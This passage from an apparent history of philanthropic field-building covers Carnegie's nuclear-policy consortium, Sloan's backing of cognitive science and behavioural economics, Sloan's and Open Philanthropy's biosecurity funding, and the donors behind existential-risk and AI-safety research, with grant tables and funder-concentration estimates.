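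On the same day, Carnegie announced $8.2 million in grants, including its share of the consortium's awards (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026)). Princeton received $800,000 and Harvard $600,000. Counting each grant once, Carnegie's and the consortium's grants total about $10.7 million, of which Carnegie supplied 77 percent. The concentration measure H, which has a maximum of 1 when there is a single funder, is therefore at least 0.77², or 0.59, for these grants. They cover only one day's announcements, however, and the other donors may give a good deal separately.

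Carnegie has given about $180 million to reduce nuclear dangers since 1983. MacArthur gave roughly three-quarters of that in Adams's seven years, when a dollar was worth more. So Carnegie has become the largest funder mainly because others left, and it would have to give far more each year than it has averaged to match MacArthur's old scale.

The consortium could still bring some variety to the agenda, since its newer members come from a different tradition. Carnegie's president, Louise Richardson, hoped to attract donors concerned with existential threats and new technologies as well as the older peace funders. The first twelve projects deal mostly with escalation, space weapons, China and the effects of nuclear war. Two have "arms control" in their titles and none has "disarmament". Titles are weak evidence of what researchers will conclude, but anyone wanting to continue Reppy and Kelleher's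 original project would find little encouragement in the list.

The consortium also chose some think tanks that take money from arms makers. The Atlantic Council won the largest award, $680,000, and the Center for a New American Security won $317,500. Funding them may be sensible, because officials listen to them, but it does little for analysts who want to work somewhere that doesn't take arms-industry money.

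Government grants are an unlikely replacement. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped the Title VI grants, closed the Pentagon's Minerva programme, which had paid for university social science on security, and fired most of the staff of the United States Institute of Peace. European governments, by contrast, have supported peace research since the 1960s, when institutes opened in cities such as Oslo, Stockholm and Frankfurt. The institutes kept operating after the Cold War, and European programmes tended more than American ones to have their own faculty and steady funding.

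New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, had joined the consortium a week earlier, and the members were planning a second call for proposals that spring.

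## Cognitive science and behavioural economics: two fields backed by Sloan

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a New York body built on a General Motors fortune, began funding cognitive science in the 1970s and behavioural economics in the 1980s. Unlike the patrons of demography and arms control, it had no policy in mind for governments to adopt when it began these programmes. Sloan later funded biosecurity for ten years, but the two earlier programmes are more closely comparable because they began within a decade of each other. Behavioural economics became an established part of economics, while cognitive scientists were still arguing in 2019 about whether their field had failed.

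### Six disciplines and a hexagon

Cognitive science treats the mind as something that processes information. Research in the field was about twenty years old when Sloan began funding it. The psychologist George Miller dated the field's conception to the second day of a 1956 symposium at MIT, where Noam Chomsky presented his theory of grammar and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a "logic machine". In 1960 Miller and Jerome Bruner opened a Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard. Carnegie gave them a grant, and McGeorge Bundy, then a Harvard dean, provided rooms.

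Each university had its own name for this work. Miller (2003) recalls in *The cognitive revolution* that the name hardly mattered until Sloan became interested in 1976. The foundation had just finished a successful programme in neuroscience, and two of its vice-presidents, who wanted to connect the brain with the mind, chose the name "cognitive science".

A year later Miller heard that a Sloan officer was thinking of recommending only artificial intelligence for funding. He argued, "shamelessly" by his own account, that Sloan's money would then go on computers, and that at least six disciplines were involved. He considered psychology, linguistics and computer science central, and neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy peripheral. Sloan agreed, partly because people had been complaining that the foundation was becoming part of MIT's endowment. Miller had helped change the foundation's agenda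 before it made its main grants.

Sloan then asked a committee from several disciplines to describe the state of the field in 1978 and recommend what to do. The committee met once, in Kansas City. Its members knew their own subjects and two or three interesting findings from the others. After some hours, the experts in one discipline would not judge work in another, so each member summarised their own field, and Miller and two other editors "patched together a report".

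The report's only figure was a hexagon with a discipline at each corner. Of the 15 possible pairs of disciplines, the editors drew lines between the 11 that already had a recognised area of joint research, such as psycholinguistics. The report also stated a common objective, to discover how the mind represents and computes things and how the brain does it. It left unclear whether the six disciplines would merge into one science or remain neighbours with a shared interest, and researchers have disagreed about this for decades.

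After a second committee reviewed the report, Sloan gave grants to several universities on condition that they spent the money on communication between disciplines. It did not require any of them to create a permanent post. Seminars and symposia flourished for several years. One of the smaller grants went to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school, who used it to start what became cognitive neuroscience. Sloan did not follow up the programme, which Miller regretted.

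Cognitive science survived Sloan's exit. More than sixty universities in North America and Europe have set up programmes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science*. The US National Science Foundation also had its own cognitive science initiative, which led to a workshop on degrees in the subject that Stillings (1993) describes in *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*.

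### Did psychology absorb the field?

In 2019 Rafael Núñez and five colleagues published "What happened to cognitive science?" Núñez works at the University of California, San Diego, in one of the few cognitive science departments. The study used two measures of what the field published and two of how it trained people, according to the summary in *Where is Cognitive Science Now?* (Rigoli, Goel and colleagues, 2020).

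| Indicator | What the study examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | The journal *Cognitive Science*, 2000–2018 | Cognitive psychology increasingly dominated |
| Authors' affiliations | 1,020 articles in the same journal | Most authors worked in psychology |
| Professors' training | The four departments of cognitive science that award PhDs | Too many psychologists, no anthropologists |
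| Course requirements | All 33 bachelor's programmes in North America | Heavy reliance on psychology, but no course that every programme required |

Núñez and his colleagues concluded that cognitive science had never become the integrated field its founders envisioned, and that its training made this unlikely to change. The journal had too little variety, and the study is sometimes taken to mean that psychology took over the field. But they also found that degrees varied so much that two students could graduate in cognitive science without having taken a single course in common.

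Eleven commentaries followed. Dedre Gentner, a psychologist at Northwestern University, accepted most of the data but rejected the test. *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (Gentner, 2019) argues that nobody should expect one theory to cover everything from neurons to metaphor. It compares the field to speakers of six languages working on a common problem, who don't need a new combined language as long as each learns one or two of the others. When neural network models challenged the field's early assumptions in the 1980s, researchers made room for them in its journal and conference after some bitter exchanges. Gentner thinks a field with a fixed theory would have missed these models.

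She also asked two founders of the Cognitive Science Society what they had intended. Donald Norman replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be a single coherent view of cognition. Allan Collins hadn't thought about it, and had just wanted a journal where people in artificial intelligence, psychology and computational linguistics could discuss related problems. Both were recalling events from forty years earlier, in answer to a critic's claim. Miller, who edited Sloan's report, remembered it differently. In 2003 he wrote of "the original dream of a unified science", which he still found hard to resist. Núñez's team seems to have described Miller's hopes fairly well but misjudged those of the society's founders rather badly.

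Gentner agrees with Núñez that psychology dominates the field. By her count, psychologists rose from about a quarter of the journal's authors in 1978 to over half in 2008. She also cites data on submissions to the journal, where psychology's share was 78 percent in 2002–2006 and 71 percent in 2015–2019, while the share for artificial intelligence and computer science fell from 25 to 12 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because authors could list several fields. Her defence of pluralism convincingly answers the charge that the field lacks a unified theory, but a field that gets about seven in ten submissions from one discipline isn't very plural.

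Some other criticisms concern method. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, points out that the study sorted journals into a branching tree, which misrepresents journals that draw on several disciplines. He adds that psychology might fail a test based on a shared curriculum. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, found that 12 percent of the themed contributions in the society's second journal dealt with anthropology or culture. But the journal's editors deliberately recruit work from outside the mainstream, so her figure is better evidence of what editors can do than of what the field produces unprompted. Núñez's team replied in *For the Sciences They Are A‐Changin’* (2020) that several disciplines working side by side are not yet an integrated field.

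Sloan required only communication, which was less than either side's ideal. The programme met that requirement while the funding lasted, but the disciplines with the fewest participants gradually dropped out afterwards.

### A few economists, for a long time

Behavioural economists use psychology to explain why people choose less rationally than standard economic models assume. The version that Sloan backed took shape in 1977–78 at CASBS, the Californian research centre that Ford had endowed. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was a fellow there, and his collaborator Amos Tversky was visiting Stanford. Richard Thaler, an untenured economist who was collecting examples of behaviour that contradicted economic theory, arranged a post down the hill to be near them. The retreat had disappointed Berelson, but it suited Thaler and Kahneman, who learned each other's subjects on long walks around it.

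Eric Wanner connected the two Sloan programmes. Before joining Sloan in 1982, he had edited a cognitive science series at Harvard University Press, with Kahneman and Tversky as advisers. At a cognitive science conference, he asked them how a foundation could bring psychology and economics together. Kahneman replied that nobody could honestly spend a large sum on it. He also said that supporting psychologists who wanted to influence economics was futile, and that Wanner should look for economists willing to be influenced.

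Wanner took the advice. Sloan's first grant, in 1983, paid for Thaler to spend a year with Kahneman in Vancouver, and a formal programme followed in 1984. Wanner later became president of the Russell Sage Foundation, which supports social science, and the two foundations ran the programme together from 1986 until Sloan left in 1989. By its own account, Russell Sage had spent $8.3 million on the field by about 2011, roughly a third of a million dollars a year. Ford had spent around ten times as much each year on the behavioural sciences in the 1950s, when a dollar bought far more.

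Floris Heukelom, a historian who interviewed Wanner, thinks the foundations' money mattered less than the "sense of mission" they gave the group. He attributes this sense of mission partly to the foundations' choosing a few researchers and supporting them until they succeeded, as American foundations often have, but mostly to Wanner's careful management. Heukelom seems right about the money, but Thaler says he decided to go "all in" during his year in California, before he had a grant from anyone, so Wanner probably did more to bring a few enthusiasts together than to make them enthusiastic.

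By choosing a few people, the programme also left others out. Svorenčík and Truc note in *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* that it was originally meant to support Herbert Simon's approach as well. Simon had argued since the 1950s that people settle for options that are good enough instead of finding the best one. Kahneman and Tversky's approach had come to dominate the programme by 1985. Older behavioural economists kept their own society and journals, and some still resent how rarely the newer ones cite them.

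### Chicago and after

In June 1986 the programme's members faced their critics at a conference at the University of Chicago, where many economists were firmly committed to rational models. Wanner recalled that the finance economists, among them Merton Miller, "were out to kill them", and that some of the papers were attempts to laugh the subject out of existence. He may remember the conference as more hostile than it was, since he was on the other side and the field later won, but the published papers do refer to clashing paradigms and turf battles.

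The published exchange with hostile leading economists prompted Thaler to start a column on "anomalies" in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, where he described findings that standard theory couldn't easily explain. Economists across the profession read the journal, which published fourteen instalments between 1987 and 1991. The group also sent its research to the leading general journals and mostly avoided specialist ones, where its opponents could have ignored it.

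Russell Sage closed the programme in 1992, after asking reviewers and participants what it had achieved. The trustees wanted the next phase to address social problems and policy, but they left it to a group of scholars, the Behavioral Economics Roundtable, to decide which projects to develop. They funded the Roundtable at a much lower yearly rate than the programme. The arrangement gave researchers more control over their agenda than almost any that Ford or MacArthur offered. It also gave the Roundtable's members power over everyone else in a small field, and Svorenčík and Truc describe them as gatekeepers as well as promoters.

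From 1994 the foundation also ran a two-week summer camp every other year for about thirty doctoral students and junior faculty. The camp was Kahneman's idea. The National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023) describes the camps as very important because most universities did not yet teach the subject. The thirteenth was in 2018, so close to 400 people had probably attended by then. David Laibson, an early student who became a Harvard professor, was by that time one of the organisers.

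The field's name took a while to settle. *Building and Defining Behavioral Economics* (Heukelom, 2011) quotes George Loewenstein recalling a meeting at the Californian centre in 1994, where he argued for "psychological economics" and lost to Thaler. The five people he lists were there together in 1997–98, so the meeting was probably later than he remembered. The foundations had used the winning name, "behavioural economics", for their programme since the 1980s.

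Kahneman won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and Thaler in 2017. By 2016, Thaler was a professor at the University of Chicago (Thaler, 2016).

### Why the outcomes differed

Economics departments and business schools hired the behavioural economists, and the main economics journals published them, so their careers fairly quickly became independent of Russell Sage. Only four departments could train doctoral students in cognitive science under that name, so most cognitive scientists had to satisfy a psychology, linguistics or computer science department first. Sloan had asked six disciplines to talk to one another, whereas Wanner, on Kahneman's advice, concentrated on persuading economists.

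The older behavioural economists had a similar idea but less success, so comparing the two groups helps test this explanation. Simon won a Nobel prize in 1978, but he rejected the standard model outright at a time when economists had great confidence in it. He later turned to cognitive science and artificial intelligence, and he left no stable group of followers in economics. Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler kept the rational model as a standard for how people ought to choose, and offered formal models of how they actually do. They also arrived when economists were already becoming more interested in data. So the foundations backed people whom economists were unusually ready to accept, and it is hard to say how much of the success was due to Wanner.

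The two outcomes are also more alike than they look, because both fields ended up largely inside one established discipline and changed it. Gentner says that cognitive science changed psychology enormously by making it respectable to build theories of what goes on inside the mind. Behavioural economics did something similar to economics, and *We're all behavioral economists now* (2019) describes the merger of behavioural and neoclassical economics as the conversion of the neoclassical side. Joining the established discipline was the goal for behavioural economics, but in cognitive science it left out anthropologists and philosophers.

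Neither programme began with a policy aim, so such an aim can't explain the difference. The lack of one does help to explain why both fields could change direction more easily than demography. Sloan had no official view of the mind that Núñez could contradict. Thaler "deliberately stayed away from policy issues" because he wanted economists to see the work as science. Russell Sage's trustees asked for policy research in 1992, but *Nudge*, the book by Thaler and Cass Sunstein that brought the field to governments, appeared only in 2008. That November the two foundations met to discuss using behavioural economics in regulation, and they made a follow-up grant of $26,055, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Behavioral Economics and Federal Government Policy*.

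Some of the field's own members came to criticise the policies it recommended, such as nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example by enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. In 2022 Loewenstein, whom the foundations had supported early in his career, and the psychologist Nick Chater argued that nudges had achieved disappointingly little and had distracted governments from changing the systems people live in. They said they were partly to blame. Svorenčík and Truc report this criticism in a history they wrote for a National Academies committee that Sloan helped to fund.

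## Biosecurity: ten years of Sloan money and what followed

In 2000, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation set out to build another field, biosecurity, this time with a practical aim. Biosecurity means protection against dangerous biological agents, whether from an attack, a laboratory accident or nature. The foundation says it spent $44.1 million on the subject over ten years, mainly because it feared biological weapons.

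Few other funders wanted to support biosecurity. In GiveWell's *Conversation with Tom Inglesby on October 2, 2013*, Inglesby, who runs the field's best-known research centre, recalled that security funders had considered biosecurity a public health issue, while public health funders had considered it a security issue. GiveWell is the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) grew, and its 2013 interviews describe the field just after Sloan left.

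### By invitation, for ten years

In GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013*, Olsiewski of Sloan explained that the foundation's staff studied the field, vetted possible grantees and then invited proposals from a small number of people and organisations. Sloan funds most subjects in ten-year cycles, so its exit from biosecurity in 2010 was normal practice and did not reflect a judgement of the work. Choosing a few people had served behavioural economics well, but anyone Sloan overlooked had no way to apply.

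The early grants went mostly to preparedness. Sloan paid to develop Ready.gov, the federal website that tells households how to prepare for emergencies, and a similar campaign in New York. It also funded Interpol's bioterrorism training for police forces, and work with engineers on filtering the air in large buildings.

Later grants dealt with biologists' own research. Sloan sponsored a National Academies study, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report, which discussed which kinds of experiment might be dangerous and called for a stronger culture of responsibility among scientists. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Crafting Strategies to Control Biological Weapons* points out that physicists had worked with security officials since the start of the nuclear age, but biologists had no such tradition. Carnegie and Sloan both list the Academies' follow-up,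 the International Biosecurity Project, among their grants.

The federal government also set up a board to advise on research that could be misused. John Dudley Miller, in *US biosecurity board reviewed*, reported that officials involved in the new programme doubted it would be easy to carry out, and they were right. The National Institutes of Health later funded experiments that made a bird flu virus able to spread between ferrets. The board first voted against publishing the results, but they were published anyway.

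Sloan's work on DNA orders had a more definite result. Laboratories buy strands of DNA by post, and the sequences of viruses such as smallpox are public, so a supplier could sell part of a dangerous virus without noticing. Screening means checking each order for such sequences before filling it. Olsiewski thought Sloan's work was partly why the government issued guidance on tracking these sales.

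### Did Sloan multiply the biodefence budget?

Sloan claims far more for the programme, saying it drew so much attention to biological threats that federal biodefence funding rose by more than 2,000 percent between 2000 and 2010.

Sloan's figure of a 2,000 percent rise means spending finished at 21 times its starting level. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson 2013) puts civilian biodefence spending at $5.65 billion in fiscal 2010, so the starting figure would have to be below $270 million. But the health department alone spent $294 million in 2001, according to *HHS Biodefense Funding*, a White House chart. Spending may have been lower in 2000, and a narrow enough definition might produce Sloan's figure.

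Other counts give much smaller increases than Sloan's. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008), which includes military programmes, puts spending at $8.97 billion in the 2009 budget request. The same organisation's figure for 2001 was $1.33 billion, so the rise was about 580 percent. *Avoiding the Plague*, from the defence think tank CSBA, estimates a rise of 330 percent after inflation by 2007. The closest figure to Sloan's is for a single programme, the health department's grants to help states prepare for bioterrorism, whose funds increased almost twentyfold after the attacks of 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office.

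The timing weakens the case for Sloan's influence more than the arithmetic does. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) shows spending rising from $1.33 billion in fiscal 2001 to $4.97 billion in fiscal 2002, which accounts for two-thirds of the increase up to the 2008 request. Fiscal 2002 began in October 2001, a few weeks after the September attacks and during the anthrax mailings to senators and journalists. The state grants had started in 1999, according to GAO's *Information on Jurisdictions' Expenditure and Reported Obligation of Program Funds* (2005), before Sloan's programme existed.

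So the attacks explain most of the increase. Sloan can more reasonably claim that it helped fund people whom officials could consult once they had money to spend. Even that claim is hard to check independently, because the book about the programme is by Gigi Gronvall, a scholar at the centre Sloan funded.

The new federal money also did little for some of Sloan's main interests. Less than 8 percent of the 2010 total went to programmes solely for biodefence; most of the rest went to programmes that also served other purposes, such as general research on infectious disease. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that under 2 percent of the money since 2001 had gone to prevention, as opposed to vaccines, detectors and hospital planning.

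### The Johns Hopkins centre and its patrons

D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded the centre at Johns Hopkins University in 1998. In 2003 he, Inglesby and Tara O'Toole accepted an offer from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a hospital system, and took about 20 staff with them. Russo called the offer lucrative in *Biodefense pioneers to start new Pittsburgh center*. The centre returned to Johns Hopkins shortly before 2017 and is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

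In the 2000s the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC got its private support mainly from UPMC and Sloan, and Inglesby thanked both in its *Annual Report 2010-2011* (2011). The following October the centre held a large conference on the ten years since the anthrax letters, partly to honour Sloan's achievements, and Sloan helped pay for it.

Carnegie was also winding down its biosecurity funding by early 2009, after spending over $11.5 million. It had begun in 2000 by supporting a stronger treaty against biological weapons, then changed its approach when the United States rejected inspections in 2001. MacArthur had stopped funding biosecurity by 2013.

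Government departments then commissioned much of the centre's work. The Center for Biosecurity of UPMC's *Annual Report 2011-2012* (2012) describes a study of new biotechnology done for the American defence and homeland security departments and the British Home Office. The Defense Department also wanted a programme to train the field's next generation, so the centre created a fellowship, Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity, with 25 members in its first class.

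In 2013 the centre had 28 staff and about $6 million a year. Its main funders included UPMC and three federal bodies. Sloan had largely withdrawn but still paid for a project on synthetic biology. Inglesby told GiveWell that many people had left the field and that researchers were losing the ability to do independent work. He also said that the budgets of federal biosecurity agencies had halved in five years. But his own analysts put civilian biodefence funding at $5.46 billion in 2008 and an estimated $5.86 billion in 2013, so he may have had particular agencies or grants in mind. The centre had clearly lost foundation money for research that no government department had requested.

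Open Philanthropy came to the same view. It made a first grant in 2016 and gave the centre $16 million over three years in January 2017. Its *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explained that reliance on government money limited the centre's independence and took up its leaders' time, and that the grant should allow "more candid policy recommendations". A funder is bound to think well of its own grant, but the centre's staff reviewed the page before publication and evidently did not object to the description.

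| Main grants from Open Philanthropy | Total over three years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | $16.0 million | $5.3 million |
| September 2019 | $20.2 million | $6.7 million |
| 2023 | $10.0 million | $3.3 million |

Open Philanthropy expected the first of these grants to raise the centre's budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million a year. The grant would then supply two-thirds of the total, so the concentration measure H would be at least (2/3)², or 0.44. Only about half of the yearly grant, $2.7 million, was due to add to the budget. The rest replaced other income, including some of what UPMC had given, and let staff give up commissioned projects they thought less important. The centre thus reduced its dependence on government partly by relying more on Open Philanthropy.

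Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Who We Are* also lists the World Health Organization and the Gates Foundation among its funders. Open Philanthropy halved the yearly rate of its main grant between 2019 and 2023, although it separately gave $3.9 million for the centre's doctoral students. These four grants come to about $50 million, more than Sloan spent on its whole programme, though a dollar bought less by then.

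### Lentzos's criticism

In biosecurity, Open Philanthropy was most concerned about global catastrophic biological risks, meaning outbreaks bad enough to threaten civilisation or humanity's survival, and it found little recent work on them. Its staff noted that the centre gave these risks a lower priority than they did but was willing to take "ongoing input". The grant was mostly unrestricted, but the plan was for the centre to spend about a third of its money and staff time on such risks.

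Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, criticized this kind of influence in 2019. She wrote that biological dangers include ordinary epidemics, careless laboratories and deliberate attacks, and that global catastrophes are among the least likely. Yet one donor, she argued, was taking up much of the field's experienced research capacity for that narrow purpose. She thought such spending could "irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking". She also objected that the donor gave large sums to a few groups, answered to no government and had gained influence faster than anyone could study its effects.

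The grant figures support her complaint about the few chosen groups. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, and the four grants to Johns Hopkins make up nearly a fifth of that amount.

The Johns Hopkins budget gives less support to Lentzos's argument. A third of the $8 million, about $2.7 million, was for work on extreme events, and the budget was expected to grow by almost exactly that amount. The remaining $5.3 million, for general work on health security, was as much as the centre had previously spent on everything. On these figures, which are the donor's plan rather than a record of what happened, the new subject did not take money from the old ones. But Lentzos was talking about experts, and a centre can't add experienced staff as quickly as it can increase its budget. If its experts spend a third of their time on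 extreme events, other work has to wait until new people have learned the job.

Some of the replies came from effective altruists, who try to direct money to where it will do the most good. They doubted that attention to extreme risks had to come at the expense of other work, and said researchers might have changed subject because the arguments convinced them. They added that governments also steer research and seldom look beyond the next election. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson 2017) estimated federal health security spending that year at $12.9 billion, about 13 percent of it, or $1.7 billion, on bioterrorism. The donor, Coefficient Giving, has averaged far less, perhaps $24 million a year, but that is a large sum in the small part of the field that does independent policy research.

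Another reply was that an unlikely event can still deserve the most attention if it would kill enough people. Suppose that each year there is a 2 percent chance of an ordinary pandemic that kills 10 million people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an engineered one that kills 4 billion. The expected deaths are 200,000 a year from the first and 400,000 from the second. If the chance of the engineered pandemic is really 1 in 100,000, its expected deaths fall to 40,000 a year and the ordinary one deserves more attention.

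Nobody knows which of those odds is more accurate. Inglesby had told GiveWell in 2013, well before the grants, that the probability of a biological attack was indeterminate rather than low. In a 2015 study by his centre, experts disagreed considerably about the likelihood of an attack. So Lentzos was too confident in calling the worst cases extremely unlikely, but the donor could not show that its priorities were right either. It had also heard the opposing case early. In GiveWell's *Michael Osterholm, Director, Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy* (2013), Osterholm, a leading epidemiologist, explained why he considered natural pandemics the most significant threat.

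It is hard to tell how many researchers agreed with Lentzos. One effective altruist who had talked to people in the field reported that they were pleased to have a new funder but uneasy about the sudden change in what got funded, and that some established researchers had switched to catastrophic risks. The effective altruist withheld details from the public so that people would keep speaking freely. This secondhand account suggests that some researchers preferred to keep their doubts private. Lentzos doesn't seem to have suffered for publishing hers. According to Think Global Health's *Filippa Lentzos*, she holds a senior university post and sits on a World Health Organization advisory group.

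### After COVID-19

A pandemic that began within a year of Lentzos's article killed tens of millions of people but did not come close to ending civilisation. It fell in the middle of her range of dangers, the part she had feared the field would neglect. It also gave some support to Open Philanthropy's 2017 argument that the two kinds of work overlap, because a country needs disease surveillance and a way to distribute vaccines in either case.

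Coefficient Giving did not move towards ordinary outbreaks afterwards. It describes COVID-19 as far from the worst case and says it focuses particularly on risks from technology, which advances in AI could make more severe. One of Lentzos's main arguments was that engineering a dangerous virus is hard even for experts, and that terrorists lack both the ability and the wish to cause mass death with one. If AI can supply the missing expertise, that weakens her point about ability but not her point about motive.

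Much of Sloan's agenda continued under the new donor. Coefficient Giving funds DNA screening and oversight of research that could be misused, both of which Sloan supported. Sloan's engineers worked on air filters, and its successor's grantees work on ultraviolet light that disinfects shared rooms. Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant included the Emerging Leaders fellowship, which began at the Defense Department's prompting.

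The biggest change was in the size of the disaster the work is meant to prevent. Sloan worried about an attack on the United States and spent a good deal on telling the public how to prepare. Coefficient Giving writes about human extinction. Its listed projects include cheap respirators for essential workers and rules on mirror bacteria, but no public campaigns like Ready.gov. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, and immune systems might not recognise them.

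Other donors have begun to fund work on different questions. Carnegie, which was leaving the field in 2009, gave $900,000 in March 2026 for work on reducing biological threats in Africa, according to the Brown Pandemic Center's *Strengthening Biological Threat Reduction in Africa* (2026).

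## Existential-risk studies: who built it, who pays and what is known of donor influence

The donor that succeeded Sloan in biosecurity is also the largest funder of existential-risk studies, but a few philosophers and programmers started the field years earlier and had to find their own patrons.

### The first institutes and their donors

The oldest organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to hasten the arrival of an AI more capable than people. In 2005 it turned to the danger that such a system might cause human extinction. The investor Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor and one of the field's earliest patrons, also became the first investor in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, after Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders.

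Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur. Martin had just given the university more than £70 million, its largest gift up to then, and a small part of it paid for a few people at FHI for three years. According to institute legend, which Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors, though the details are hazy.

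Anders Sandberg, one of the first people Bostrom hired, reports in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that until 2016 about 60 percent of its money came from the Oxford school that Martin had funded. Another 20 percent came from Amlin, an insurer that wanted research on its risk models, and 20 percent came from private donors. These shares add up to 100 percent without the European research grants that Sandberg also mentions, so they presumably cover only gifts and contracts.

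The institute began with three paid researchers besides Bostrom. Much of their early work was on the ethics of human enhancement, funded by a European Union project. Sandberg quotes a complaint that, without private money, FHI had to seek academic grants and do less relevant work to get them. With a sympathetic donor, these researchers could choose their own questions.

Scholars also started the turn towards AI. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical researchers over the next two years, before most of the large donors to AI safety had begun giving. In the behavioural sciences, by contrast, the foundations acted first, according to Hauptmann's records.

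Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012, with an FHI administrator as its first executive director. One of its three founders, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, was an early donor. The Future of Life Institute, an American charity, made its first research grants in 2015 with money from Elon Musk, including $1.8 million to FHI's researchers. The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that supports research of all kinds, paid for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 2016.

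More than one donor could be credited with starting serious funding. Ough calls Musk's donation the first major money for AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI from causing severe harm. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the organization, then called Open Philanthropy, "jumpstarted" the field from 2015. By then, MIRI had relied on private donations for fifteen years.

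### Familiar tools, with one missing

Ruml or Bundy would have recognised most of the methods used to build the field. FHI brought scattered researchers together at a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008 and published a book of essays on the subject the same year. In 2018 it began a two-year scheme for young researchers and scholarships for Oxford doctoral students. It had also started a group blog in 2006, which led to LessWrong, the online forum where much of the field's debate still takes place.

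Training has grown fastest. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran as a side project. The programme, now called MATS, had five fellows in its first cohort. According to Coefficient Giving, it now takes around 100 fellows at a time, admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Those alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies.

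The field was built without endowed posts. Sandberg lists grants, contracts and donations to FHI, but no endowment. FHI deliberately hired people for two or three years at a time, because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and FHI offered extensions to perhaps 30 percent of them. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual people, but it also meant that most of the field's best-known researchers at Oxford had no permanent job to protect them if they annoyed someone.

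### A donor that could not save its grantee

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The two grants totalled more than three times what Martin's school, Amlin and private donors had provided over the previous decade. The money came with few conditions, and the staff grew to about 40.

Oxford's philosophy faculty still controlled hiring, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from recruiting or raising money. A large part of the 2018 grant went unspent. FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy and said it had taken 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account. A former colleague thought FHI had brought trouble on itself by being uncooperative, and Sandberg concedes that it put too little effort into university politics. The faculty also wanted papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI wanted ideas that might be useful.

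According to Ough, FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and the request was badly received. The faculty let the remaining contracts lapse, and the institute closed in April 2024. Ough's magazine discloses that it is also funded by Open Philanthropy.

A rich donor therefore had less power over a university than critics of foundations might expect. The field also lost a university base when FHI closed. FHI's AI governance team had already left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation, and much of the field now works in similar organisations. These can hire quickly, but they can't offer tenure and have no tuition income.

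### The money in 2025 and 2026

The best public list of funders, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), covers only AI safety. It combines the funders' own figures with estimates. Manifund runs a grants platform and is itself on the list.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
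| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no yearly figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

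Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The $409 million includes 189 grants totalling $324 million from its AI fund and 43 grants totalling $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks generally. Some grants do not appear in its public database, so the actual total is probably higher.

The 2026 figures are much less certain. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and its chief executive warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically. Macroscopic's figure is a maximum that also covers animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November.

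The concentration measure H, the sum of the funders' squared shares, is high for 2025:

H = 0.72² + 0.11² + 0.06² + 0.05² + … ≈ 0.54

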